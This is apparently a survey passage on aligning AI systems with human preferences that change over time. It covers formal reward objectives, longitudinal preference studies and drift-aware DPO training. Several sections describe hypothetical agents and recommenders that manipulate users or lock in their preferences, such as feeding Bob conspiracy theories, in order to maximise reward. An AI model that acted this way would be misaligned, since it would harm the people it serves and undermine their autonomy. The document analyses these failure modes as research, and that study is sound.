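maximise the expected sum of R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) over all steps t,

where θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start. Developers could end up with this objective by learning a reward model once and then training an agent to maximise it over long interactions. It has some appeal as a safeguard. If the agent's score never depends on what the person comes to think, the agent seems to have no reason to change the person's mind.

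One drawback appears when a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user, Charlie, while Charlie approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot will tend to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have begun to question them.

The agent can also have a reason to prevent change, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences. If the agent did nothing, he would return to his natural state at the next step. But by his initial preferences, doing nothing scores −100 and showing him more conspiracy theories scores 100, so the agent keeps showing them. If Bob returned to his natural state anyway, the agent would make him a conspiracy theorist again. It would score that step at 100, although Bob would score it at −100 at that moment.

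An agent can lock in a person's preferences without persuasion, by keeping the person from experiences that would change them. In an example based on the cooking game Overcooked, a robot and a human player earn points by putting onions in pots and delivering plates of soup. Doing either job makes the player like it more. A player who at first cares only about plates will care about both jobs equally after delivering one onion. Judged by the player's initial preferences, this is a loss, because the player will then spend less time on plates. A robot serving those initial preferences therefore has an incentive to stop the player from ever delivering an onion, even when an onion would raise the score.

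The initial-reward objective can also lead an assistant to move people away from the preferences it serves. In one example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is to get Derek into poetry and then encourage him to stay there indefinitely, even though by then he scores every step at −10. With other numbers, he could be arbitrarily unhappy. The assistant began with an accurate model, and Derek would still want to be a poet without its help, so the assistant caused the whole gap between its model and his current preferences.

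Periodic retraining would help Derek more than Bob the theorist. If the assistant relearned Derek's preferences before every action, it would stop encouraging him once he had come to dislike being a poet, but it would already have talked him into becoming one. In Bob's case, each new reward model would learn that he wants more conspiracy theories, and the system would keep supplying them. Retraining would help him only if something else changed his mind first, since the system would then learn his new preference and leave him alone.

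### Serving preferences as they change

The real-time reward objective instead evaluates each step t with R_θₜ, the reward function the person has at that step, which replaces R_θ₀ in the sum. A recommender that maximises its users' total clicks over time comes close to this objective, because each click reflects what a user wants at that moment.

No preference goes out of date under this objective, but the agent can now raise its total by changing θ. Bob gives his first conspiracy theory −100, whereas doing nothing would have earned 10. Every later step then earns 100 instead of 10. Over two steps, doing nothing earns more in total, 20 compared with 0. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns more, 100 compared with 30, and the difference grows by 90 with each further step.

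Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing a person if the person's reward functions develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. The definition covers side effects as well as deliberate manipulation, so an agent can have an influence incentive without representing the person's preferences.

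Their Theorem 1 extends Bob's arithmetic to a class of problems with finitely many states and actions, no randomness, and two reward functions with an irreversible switch from one to the other. Suppose the agent can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it can by avoiding the switch for ever. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough. The proof works because the agent pays the cost of influence once, while the higher average adds to its total at every later step. The advantage can be tiny. If Bob the theorist scored conspiracy theories at 11 instead of 100, showing them would be the better policy for any horizon of 112 steps or more. (Bob can switch back, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to him, but the reasoning is the same.)

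Maximizing real-time reward can mean acting against a preference that the person never loses. In another example, a person in one cognitive state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence puts them in a second state, where they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers inaction in both states, but the optimal policy influences them at every step except the last, because both actions score 20 points higher in the second state. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to choices between the two actions could not detect this shift.

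Keeping horizons short, as Theorem 1 suggests, rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but not influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a recommender more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned with its recommendations later. A system that looks one step ahead will always choose clickbait, while one with a longer horizon can learn that clickbait loses more engagement than it gains. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover how to make its users addicted, which a system planning only one step ahead could not do. Lengthening the horizon has no consistent effect on whether influence is optimal. Carroll and colleagues constructed a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one.

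Developers may also misjudge how far ahead their system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Such a system makes one choice at a time, but the quantity it predicts depends on all the recommendations that follow. If its predictions are accurate enough and developers keep deploying it and retraining it on the results, it ends up with the policy that long-horizon training would have produced.

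### Eight objectives compared

The table lists the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. Bob starts in his natural state, and Derek starts with his ambition to write poetry.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Influences Bob? | Influences Derek? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes | Lock-in, and possible misery later |
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Yes, over three or more steps | No | Changing the person can raise the total |
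| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last step | The agent only has to win over the final self |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the agent | No | Yes | No credit for helping people improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no influence allowed | No | No | Often permits little beyond inaction |
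| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes | Misses long-term costs and limits capability |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | The designer has to know which self is right |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | No | No | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward has the weakest protection against influence, although it rests on the reasonable idea that people judge best in retrospect. A single step is enough to make influencing Bob worthwhile, because he ends the step as a theorist and scores it at 100, whereas he would have given 10 if the system had left him alone. Alice's assistant would also do well under this objective, because she is content at the end.

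Under the natural shifts objective, the agent serves the preferences the person would have had without the agent. This objective looks like the best candidate for an agent that should follow real change and ignore change it caused, but it can still lead to a bad result. In the Derek example, Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet if left alone, so the agent still pushes him into a life that the real Derek dislikes. A designer also can't observe the preferences that this objective serves.

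Privileged reward includes proposals to serve the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. This would settle Bob's case if everyone agreed on what an informed Bob would want. However, no real person reaches that idealised state, so nobody can collect feedback from someone in it.

The objectives match real training methods only approximately. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots, resembles final reward if each fragment of text counts as a step, because people judge the finished answer. If each reply counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward. The comparison also assumes that the agent can infer a person's cognitive state from the available context, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that training covers the states that users will be in. When these assumptions fail, Carroll and colleagues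 expect the reward model to be an unstructured mixture of different people in different states of mind, which amounts to privileged reward with a θ that nobody chose. In addition, the people who rate answers are often not the people who use the system, and training then directly rewards influence over the raters. The analysis identifies possible failures of these objectives but doesn't estimate how often they occur in real systems.

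### Policies that every version of the person accepts

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal for avoiding the choice between selves. It starts from a condition called unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π according to R_θ. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach.

The agent then picks a policy that meets this condition and is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other qualifying policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others. The agent can do this without comparing how strong different versions' preferences are.

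One criterion allows an AI system to influence a person's preferences if every version of that person, before and after the change, accepts the influence. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the system encouraged. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that remaining stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career, but the criterion doesn't determine which.

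Inaction is the only policy acceptable to all of Bob's possible selves. Natural Bob gives ten steps of inaction a score of 100, but showing him even one conspiracy theory lowers the score to −10. Diana's case has the same numbers, so her trainer may never nudge her to exercise. Each additional cognitive state that a person could reach adds another condition and can only shrink the set of acceptable policies. Some of these states may exist only because the agent could manipulate the person into them, but a policy that fails their conditions is still ruled out.

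*Constructive Alignment* objects that if doing nothing always satisfies a criterion, that criterion makes alignment trivial. It argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so designers should govern it. It proposes limits on how an agent may change a person over time. One limit, inner coherence, caps the conflict the agent may create between layers of preference, such as a craving and a long-term commitment. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how much the person may regret the whole course of events when looking back from the end.

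These limits would let Diana's trainer do something. But reflective endorsement relies on the person's final judgement, so by itself it has the same weakness as final reward. Alice's case would pass the test, so the proposal needs its separate restrictions on manipulation and on distorting beliefs to rule out her assistant's behaviour. Somebody has to decide how strict each restriction should be. ParetoUD avoids such decisions but is less useful.

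Comparing a policy with inaction doesn't avoid these difficulties entirely, because inaction is hard to define. For a social media feed, researchers have used posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations, and no platform at all as the neutral baseline. A policy could be better than one baseline for every version of a user and worse than another. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

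### The claims of past preferences

The example of Derek comes from a case in *Reasons and Persons*, a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit. One theory Parfit discusses, the present-aim theory, holds that a person's present aims should guide what they do. On this view, an assistant has reason to help Derek become a poet only while he wants to be one. Carroll and colleagues describe the theory as broadly equivalent to the initial-reward objective, possibly with replanning at each step. The replanning is essential, because without it the agent keeps serving an aim the person may have since given up.

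Some past preferences have a better claim to be served than Derek's. Alice told her assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food because she expected to make them. Economists who study self-control describe people who can't stick to their own plans and get someone else to enforce them. An assistant that gave in at Alice's first request would be useless for this purpose. Illingworth's rule about peer-reviewed papers, by contrast, was never meant to withstand a change of mind. An earlier preference therefore seems to deserve more weight when the person adopted it to bind their later self. Even then, somebody has to judge whether Alice is giving in to temptation or has reconsidered.

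The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's more general answer is to give every past, present and future self some weight and follow the weighted total. If Bob's two selves each have a fixed weight, doing nothing is the better policy only when natural Bob's weight is above about 65%. The answer therefore depends on the weights someone chooses. Carroll and colleagues add that if the agent reassessed the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans.

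### Whether people have true preferences at all

A more radical objection is that there is no single set of true preferences for a model to fall behind. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people have several layers of preference at once, from momentary wants to lasting values, and that they partly construct their preferences when asked about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. A stored preference and a new one may therefore differ because the person was asked in different ways.

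Carroll and colleagues share much of this doubt. They define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would output if applied to that person now. Such methods pick up hunger, mistaken beliefs and passing moods along with lasting preferences. Someone who declines breakfast because they have just eaten has arguably not changed their preferences, but the reward function learned from them may well change. A perfect method might explain all such changes with a single fixed reward function. Nobody has that method, so designers will face apparent changes in preference even if the underlying preferences are stable.

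A designer can always make θ part of the state of the world and use one fixed reward function that takes it into account. Once the designer has decided how to score a whole course of events, an ordinary MDP that records the full history can express that decision exactly. But the designer still has to make the decision, and writing "Bob's satisfaction, given his state of mind" as a single function doesn't settle whether the agent should change Bob to make him easier to satisfy.

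The objection is weaker for narrow tasks. Any sensible way of asking people who have moved house would show that they want deliveries at the new address, so an agent that uses the old one is out of date.

### Alignment that moves with the user

Static alignment fixes an agent's goals at the end of training, while dynamic alignment updates them as people change. The main argument for dynamic alignment is that a static agent can hold people back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies this with a model of users and their personal assistants.

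The model represents a user's values, the assistant's estimate of those values, and the values that would best suit current social conditions as points in a space. At each step the user moves a fraction w of the way towards the values that suit conditions, and a fraction α towards the assistant's estimate, because dealing with the assistant reinforces the values it has on record. The estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user. If conditions change at a steady speed v, a single user and assistant settle into constant distances:

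user's distance behind conditions = v(α + λ)/(λw)

assistant's distance behind the user = v/λ.

With the paper's default values of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a user whom the assistant doesn't influence lags behind conditions by 20 steps' worth of change. This lag doubles to 40 at α = 0.1 and reaches 120 at α = 0.5, but the assistant always stays 10 steps behind the user. A developer who checked only how well the assistant's estimate matched the user would therefore see no sign that the assistant was slowing the user down.

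In simulations, Tomašev and colleagues also subjected populations of users to a sudden, extreme change in conditions. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 remained badly adapted but kept using their assistants. In the model, people stop using an assistant when its estimate of them is wrong, but these users had fallen out of date along with their assistants.

By the paper's Theorem 4.1, the combined error of user and assistant always increases with α, so any fixed strength of influence adds error. This result depends heavily on the model's set-up, in which the assistant can pull users only towards their own past and cannot help them learn. The model is also set up so that adapting to social conditions is beneficial, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting them is sometimes morally necessary.

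Faster updating greatly reduces the problem in this model. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, the user is 22 steps behind conditions, compared with 20 without influence. Yet Bob the theorist gained nothing from an agent that relearned his preferences before every action. The users in the model keep learning from the world whatever their assistants do, whereas Bob recovers only if the agent stops. Dynamic alignment seems to work well for people whose preferences also change through sources outside the agent, and poorly for people who get most of their information through it.

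*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop for language models, which learn from people's preferences and influence those preferences in turn. Fitting a model to each user leaves the loop in place, because each person then has a small echo chamber instead of sharing one with everybody.

A dynamic agent also needs a rule for which changes to follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral choices came to depend on fewer features of each case over repeated sessions. An AI system should follow this change if they had worked out what mattered to them, but it should arguably keep to their earlier choices if they were no longer considering all the information. It may not be possible to tell which happened from the choices alone.

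Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a definitive standard of optimal behaviour for people who change. They see designers choosing between cautious agents that clearly add value but may do little, and more useful agents that depend on difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic. People help friends and relatives through changes of mind without a theory of which self's preferences count, and societies make collective decisions despite proofs that no method of combining different people's preferences is perfect. AI assistants might likewise make trade-offs that people find acceptable. The comparison with friends is limited, however, because a friend doesn't usually search through thousands of conversations for whatever makes people report the most satisfaction.

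## Studies that measure the same people's preferences repeatedly

Formal models show what could go wrong when people's preferences change, but not how often those preferences change. To find that out, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions more than once. However, people's answers can change for many reasons other than a new preference.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot replies, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had originally called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. This is a tiny sample, but it shows that a changed answer is weak evidence of a changed preference. Someone whose preferences never change, but who gives their usual answer only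 80% of the time, will also agree with their earlier self in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²).

### Kidney-allocation choices over five sessions

*Moral Change or Noise?* followed many more people. In the study, members of the public chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, their dependent children, their time on the waiting list and their past violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, on average about 45 hours apart. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three valid sessions, of whom 132 completed all five.

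Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other; in the two hardest, four favoured each. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions to make repeats harder to recognise.

Response stability is the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who saw a comparison ten times and chose Patient A in eight of them has a response stability of 0.8. On average, participants departed from their more frequent answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on the harder comparisons. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would do so 34% to 38% of the time, depending on how many sessions they attended.

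Participants were also less consistent when they weighed more features and when they took longer to answer. The researchers conclude that the instability isn't just random noise, because it depends on how people make decisions. The link between difficulty and inconsistency doesn't support this conclusion, because noise alone would produce it. They measured difficulty by how close the two patients' scores were in a model of the participant's choices, and in the Bradley-Terry model, even a person with fixed preferences chooses less predictably when two options have similar scores.

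The score also pools repeats within a session with repeats across sessions. Separating them would help distinguish drift from noise. A session took only about 22 minutes, so if someone gives two different answers within one, the difference is probably noise, and only additional disagreement between sessions would suggest drift.

Model stability measures whether a person's overall way of choosing has changed. For each participant and session, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the person's choices from the patients' features. They then had the models from two sessions predict choices in 10,000 random comparisons and calculated

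model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A model stability of 1 means the two models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. If they agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6.

Model stability was lower between sessions that were further apart, but its correlation with elapsed time was only −0.12. Two models fitted to 60 noisy choices each will disagree somewhat even if the person's preferences haven't changed, so only the part of the disagreement that grows with time is evidence of drift, and that part was small here. Participants who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average, so the study provides little evidence about drift over months.

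### Stable and unstable participants

The researchers split participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models from different sessions | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more complex rules |
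| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

Noise could produce much of the pattern in the last group, which looks like the best evidence of changing preferences. If someone answers erratically, the weights fitted to their choices will change from session to session. This group also answered faster than the group with unstable answers and stable models, which may mean they deliberated less. The study reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total change in their weights. That total adds up squared changes and can never fall, so it would have risen for anyone whose fitted weights changed at all.

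To test how instability affects AI systems, the researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on everyone's choices together. The difference between the two groups was then only 5 percentage points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the small network in every group.

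Part of the difference follows from how the researchers defined the groups. If someone departs from their usual answer to a question 20% of the time, even the best possible model of their preferences will get that question wrong 20% of the time. So these figures mainly show that inconsistent people are hard to predict.

A better test of drift is to train on one session and predict choices in later ones. For the least stable group, error rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of the four tests, and the effect narrowly missed significance in the fourth (p = 0.06). For networks trained on that group's first session, the study's regression implies a modest rise in error, from about 27% at the tenth question after training to 31% at the 240th. For the most stable group, it implies a rise from about 15% to 17%. Most of the gap between the groups therefore existed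 before the networks had much time to go out of date.

Error could also rise because participants became more careless in later sessions, which would make those sessions harder for any model to predict even if preferences had not changed. Training on the last session and predicting the earlier ones would help separate the two explanations. Drift should make error grow with the time between sessions in either direction, whereas growing carelessness should make the late sessions hard to predict whichever session the model was trained on.

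The researchers also asked people who completed all five sessions how they had decided. Participants scored and ranked the eight features by influence and could explain their strategy in words. Their scores matched the fitted models least well in the two groups with stable answers, who used few features but reported that more of them mattered. The difference between groups was borderline for the scores (p = 0.05) and not significant for the rankings or the written strategies. Still, people who chose consistently were no better at describing their own rule, so an agent can't assume that a consistent user will describe theirs accurately.

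### Everyday preferences before and after life events

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected data on everyday preferences to make the simulated users in a test of AI models more realistic. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys and gave 83,024 ratings. In each survey, they rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale, including preferences about spicy food, crowded places and making personal sacrifices to help others.

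In each survey, participants also named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and picked six preferences it might affect. They rated these six before the event and again in the next survey. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5% of 470 completed or ongoing events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved did so by an average of 3.64 points, more than half the length of the scale.

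The 17.5% depends heavily on the three-point threshold. The share is 69.6% with a threshold of one point, 45.7% with two, and 6.6% with four. The definition also leaves out events after which only one rating moved, or all six did. That suits its purpose of setting how often a life event changes several related preferences of a simulated user, but the 17.5% doesn't estimate how often people change their minds. Participants picked preferences they expected the event to affect, so other preferences may well have moved less.

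A before-and-after comparison also can't separate change from noise. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving by three points or more for no lasting reason, about 18% of events would meet the definition without any preference having changed. There is some evidence against this explanation, because an average of 2.61 ratings moved in the events that qualified, compared with about 2.2 if the ratings had moved independently. Large moves therefore tended to occur together, which could happen because an event changed several related preferences or because a participant filled in one of the two surveys carelessly.

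The dataset includes a possible comparison group of people who had no event, since some participants planned one, rated six preferences and then had to delay or cancel it. If their ratings changed as much as those of people whose plans went ahead, the events would explain little of the change. Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of their main estimate and give no rate of change for them. The comparison would also be imperfect, because having to cancel a trip may affect how someone feels about travel.

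Participants also forecast their own future ratings at every survey. Economists have found that people tend to underestimate how much their tastes will change, which they call projection bias. If people could forecast these changes well, an agent could ask them in advance. Li and colleagues suggest using the data to test whether forecasts are flatter than the ratings that followed, but don't report how accurate the forecasts were. Noise complicates this test too, because someone whose preference stays the same should forecast a flat line, but their later ratings will still vary around it.

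The sample was also unusual, since almost all the participants were between 18 and 39 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Thirteen weeks is much longer than the kidney study lasted, but short compared with the years someone might use an assistant. Li and colleagues point out that longer studies have followed broad personality traits through major life events, but not the everyday preferences an assistant would need to know.

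### Differences between contexts

People can also behave differently from one situation to the next without changing over time. Li and colleagues cite a finding of this kind as a reason to model preferences as changing states. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) used three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each person's posts coming from different communities. For each post, a language model answered questionnaires on personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk as if it were the person who wrote it. Differences between posts by the same person accounted for 72% to 74% of the variation in scores, and differences between people accounted for the rest.

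The analysis compares communities rather than dates, so these figures don't measure preference drift. A person may post anxiously in a support forum and confidently in a forum about money in the same week. An assistant could easily mistake this difference for change. If a user likes blunt feedback on work documents and gentler feedback on personal writing, an agent that treats every new message as an update will keep overwriting a preference that is still correct.

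The figures also include measurement error. If people didn't differ at all and every post's score was random, their three-post averages would still differ by chance, with a third of the variance of single posts. An uncorrected calculation would then attribute (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25% of the variation to differences between people. The reported 26% to 28% is barely higher. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that having only three posts per person inflates this share. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, corrected for this and found that only about 1% of the variation in the five personality traits was between people.

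The scores seem more likely to be a poor measure of personality than stronger evidence for state over trait. Taken at face value, they would mean that people hardly differ in how extraverted they are, whereas the earlier psychological research that Harry and colleagues cite typically puts the between-person share at 20% to 40%. Harry and colleagues also used two methods to extract information from the posts, and the resulting scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06.

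The researchers argue that noise can't explain their result because the between-person share was nearly the same for all 26 scales. Yet a 25% floor would also produce this similarity. The scores do show that context has some effect on what people write. Posts in a forum about suicide, for example, scored higher on neuroticism, as the researchers had predicted. But the data can't support a precise split between lasting traits and passing states.

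### Separating drift from noise

Two measurements aren't enough to separate noise from drift, but a longer series can do it under some assumptions. Suppose that each rating is the person's true preference plus independent noise with variance σ². Suppose also that the true preference takes a random step between surveys, with variance d². For two ratings k surveys apart,

average squared change = 2σ² + k × d².

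The noise term is the same for any interval k, while the drift term grows with k. If researchers plot the squared change against k, the slope of the line gives the drift, and the line's height at k = 0 gives the noise.

Drift can be hard to detect in short studies because most of the measured change is noise. Suppose that ratings have a noise variance of 1, that surveys are two weeks apart and that drift adds 0.1 to the variance between one survey and the next. After two weeks the average squared change is 2.1, and only 5% of it comes from drift. After 12 weeks the share is 23%. Drift contributes as much as noise only after 40 weeks, when it has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on the scale, which is enough to matter for an assistant. Weak evidence of drift over a few days or weeks is therefore compatible with substantial drift over a year, although it doesn't show that such drift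 occurs.

Real preferences may not move in random steps. A bad mood can last through several surveys and then pass, and a new baby can change many preferences at once. Li and colleagues' data cover seven surveys, so researchers could check whether a rating that changed after an event stayed at its new level. If it returned to its old level at the next survey, the change was probably noise or a temporary reaction.

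### Why choices can't distinguish conviction from fatigue

Even a lasting change in someone's choices may not be one an agent should follow. The people in the kidney study who came to rely more on their most important feature may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and started using a shortcut.

A participant might at first weigh both the years of life a patient would gain and their time on the waiting list, but by the fifth session consider only the years of life. She may have decided that waiting time shouldn't count, or she may still think it should but no longer make the effort to compare it. She would choose the same patient in every comparison either way, so her choices in that session can't be evidence for one explanation over the other, however many comparisons she completes.

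Carelessness that affects all features equally causes a related problem. In a Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing one patient over another depends on the difference between their scores divided by the amount of noise. A two-point difference gives a probability of 88%. Doubling the noise lowers the probability to 73%, the same as for a one-point difference with the original noise. Choices alone therefore can't show whether someone now cares half as much about everything or has become twice as erratic.

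This makes any fixed rule for weighting old and new choices risky. An algorithm that always favours recent data will learn the shortcuts that users take when tired, and one that treats inconsistency as noise will adapt too slowly when people really change their minds.

Researchers therefore need evidence other than choices. They could test people again after a long break to see whether the neglected features matter again. They could also ask people for their reasons, as the kidney researchers recommend, though in that study participants' accounts of their own rules didn't always match their choices. More directly, they could show people two of their own conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by now. An assistant could do the same when a user's recent choices contradict an earlier instruction, as long as it didn't ask so often that the user got tired of answering.

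## Training experiments with simulated preference change

Simulating preference change lets researchers measure exactly how wrong a model trained on old preferences is. They can't do this with real people, because nobody knows for certain what people prefer after they change their answers. In a simulation, researchers label the data with one set of preferences up to a chosen date and a different set after it, then train a model on all the data and test it against the second set. These experiments can show how a given amount of change affects a training method, but not how much real people's preferences change.

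### A change of mind as label noise

Suppose a dataset contains 100 comparisons of the same two answers, one from each of 100 weeks. People preferred answer A for the first 80 weeks and answer B for the last 20. A plain Bradley-Terry fit doesn't use the dates. It sets r(A) − r(B) to log(80/20), or about 1.39, which predicts that people will choose A 80% of the time. The fit would be the same if people had preferred A throughout but picked the wrong answer one time in five. Ordinary preference training therefore treats a change of mind as label noise, and a model trained on these data will favour A although everyone now prefers B.

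Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, correct for this by giving older comparisons less weight. Their method modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO uses a property of the usual training objective, the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. For the model π that maximises this objective,

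r(x, y) = β log[π(y given x) / π₀(y given x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt x,

where π₀ is the starting model. The model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward, which is high for answers that training has made more likely. The last term cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. DPO puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises the same loss that developers use to fit a reward model.

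Non-Stationary DPO first adds a date to the reward, so that the probability of someone preferring a to b at time t is

sigmoid(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t)).

It then estimates only the reward at the current time T by multiplying the loss term for each comparison from step t by γ^(T−t−1), where γ is between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons, from step T − 1, have a weight of 1, those from the step before have a weight of γ, and so on. If γ is 0.95, a comparison 50 steps older than the newest counts for about 8% as much. If γ is 1, the method is ordinary DPO.

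In DPO, a comparison changes the model more if the model currently ranks the two answers the other way round. Once a model has learned a new preference, the outdated comparisons contradict it, so each of them changes the model more than a recent one does. Discounting the older comparisons counteracts this effect.

### How discounting limits the lag

In the earlier example of a taste that rises by v at every step, an equally weighted average falls further behind as records accumulate. If a record that is k steps old instead has a weight of γ^k, then

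lag = v × (0 + γ + 2γ² + …) / (1 + γ + γ² + …) = vγ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95, the lag never exceeds 19 steps' worth of change, however long the agent keeps collecting records.

Discounting also shortens the delay after a sudden change. Someone who goes back to meat after 300 vegetarian dinners would need 14 dinners with meat, instead of 300, for meat to make up half of the weighted record. But a two-week holiday with unusual food would shift the record just as much.

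Son and colleagues used 100 time steps and γ = 0.95 in most of their language model experiments. The table shows how much of the weight falls on comparisons made after preferences change. The last column shows how many equally weighted steps would give an equally noisy average.

| γ | Change at step 51 | Change at step 66 | Change at step 81 | Equivalent number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 50% | 35% | 20% | 100 |
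| 0.99 | 62% | 47% | 29% | 92 |
| 0.95 | 93% | 84% | 64.5% | 39 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 97% | 88% | 19 |

If the old and new preferences conflict completely, a model tends to learn whichever has more than half of the weight. For a change at step 81, the new preferences have more than half at γ = 0.95 but not at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.95, however, the data are worth only about 39% as much as they would be if nothing had changed.

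A sliding window, the main alternative to discounting, gives equal weight to all comparisons up to a certain age and discards the rest. Under steady drift it has no advantage, because a window with the same noise has the same lag. For example, a 39-step window and discounting at 0.95 both lag by 19 steps. Twenty steps after a sudden change, however, discounting gives the new preference about 64% of the weight and the window gives it 51%. After 39 steps the window has dropped the old preference entirely, while discounting still gives it 14%.

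### Fresh data and enough data

Son and colleagues distinguish learning error, which comes from having a limited number of noisy comparisons, from tracking error, which comes from using comparisons that people made under earlier preferences. Lowering γ reduces tracking error but leaves less usable data.

The best compromise depends on how much preferences change. Son and colleagues don't assume any particular pattern of change, only that the total is no more than a known limit B, called the variation budget. The total is the sum of the distances that the true preference parameters move between one step and the next, so a single jump can use up the budget as easily as many small moves. They set

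γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)),

where d is the number of parameters. In their synthetic test, the parameters move a total distance of about 3.1, d is 8 and T is 101, so the formula gives a γ of about 0.94.

With this choice, the regret is at most of the order of d√B × n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. Regret here means the expected reward, measured by current preferences, that people lose by having the trained model instead of the best possible one. The usual bound without drift shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data with drift, compared with four times without it.

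Even this slow improvement requires the total change in preferences, B, to stay limited. In the analysis, more comparisons mean more time steps, so if preferences drift at a steady speed, B grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, n. The bound then rises as data accumulate. A rising upper bound doesn't prove that performance would get worse, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for someone whose preferences never settle.

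The trade-off is easier to see in a result from *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026), which analyses a recommender that discards its data and starts again every H rounds. If preferences move by a total of P over T rounds, the total regret is of the order of

HP + dT/√H.

The first term is the regret from using old data, which grows the longer the recommender waits before restarting. The second is the regret from having too little data, which grows the more often it restarts. The best H is (dT/P)^(2/3). If preferences change eight times as much, the recommender should restart four times as often, and its regret will still double. The paper cites a lower bound of the same order, so even a learner with an ideal memory length can't avoid roughly this much regret.

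### Results with simulated drift

The synthetic test of Non-Stationary DPO had 20 comparisons in each of 100 steps. The true preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33 and then stayed fixed. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model's implied reward is higher for the answer that current preferences favour. Non-Stationary DPO's accuracy stayed above 80% for every discount factor γ between 0.5 and 0.97, while ordinary DPO did much worse. Training on a sliding window of recent comparisons could match discounting, but the results were more sensitive to the window's length. The best window was 33 steps, which covers almost exactly the period after the preferences settled. Larger windows included conflicting comparisons from earlier steps, and the model trained more slowly with a window of ten steps.

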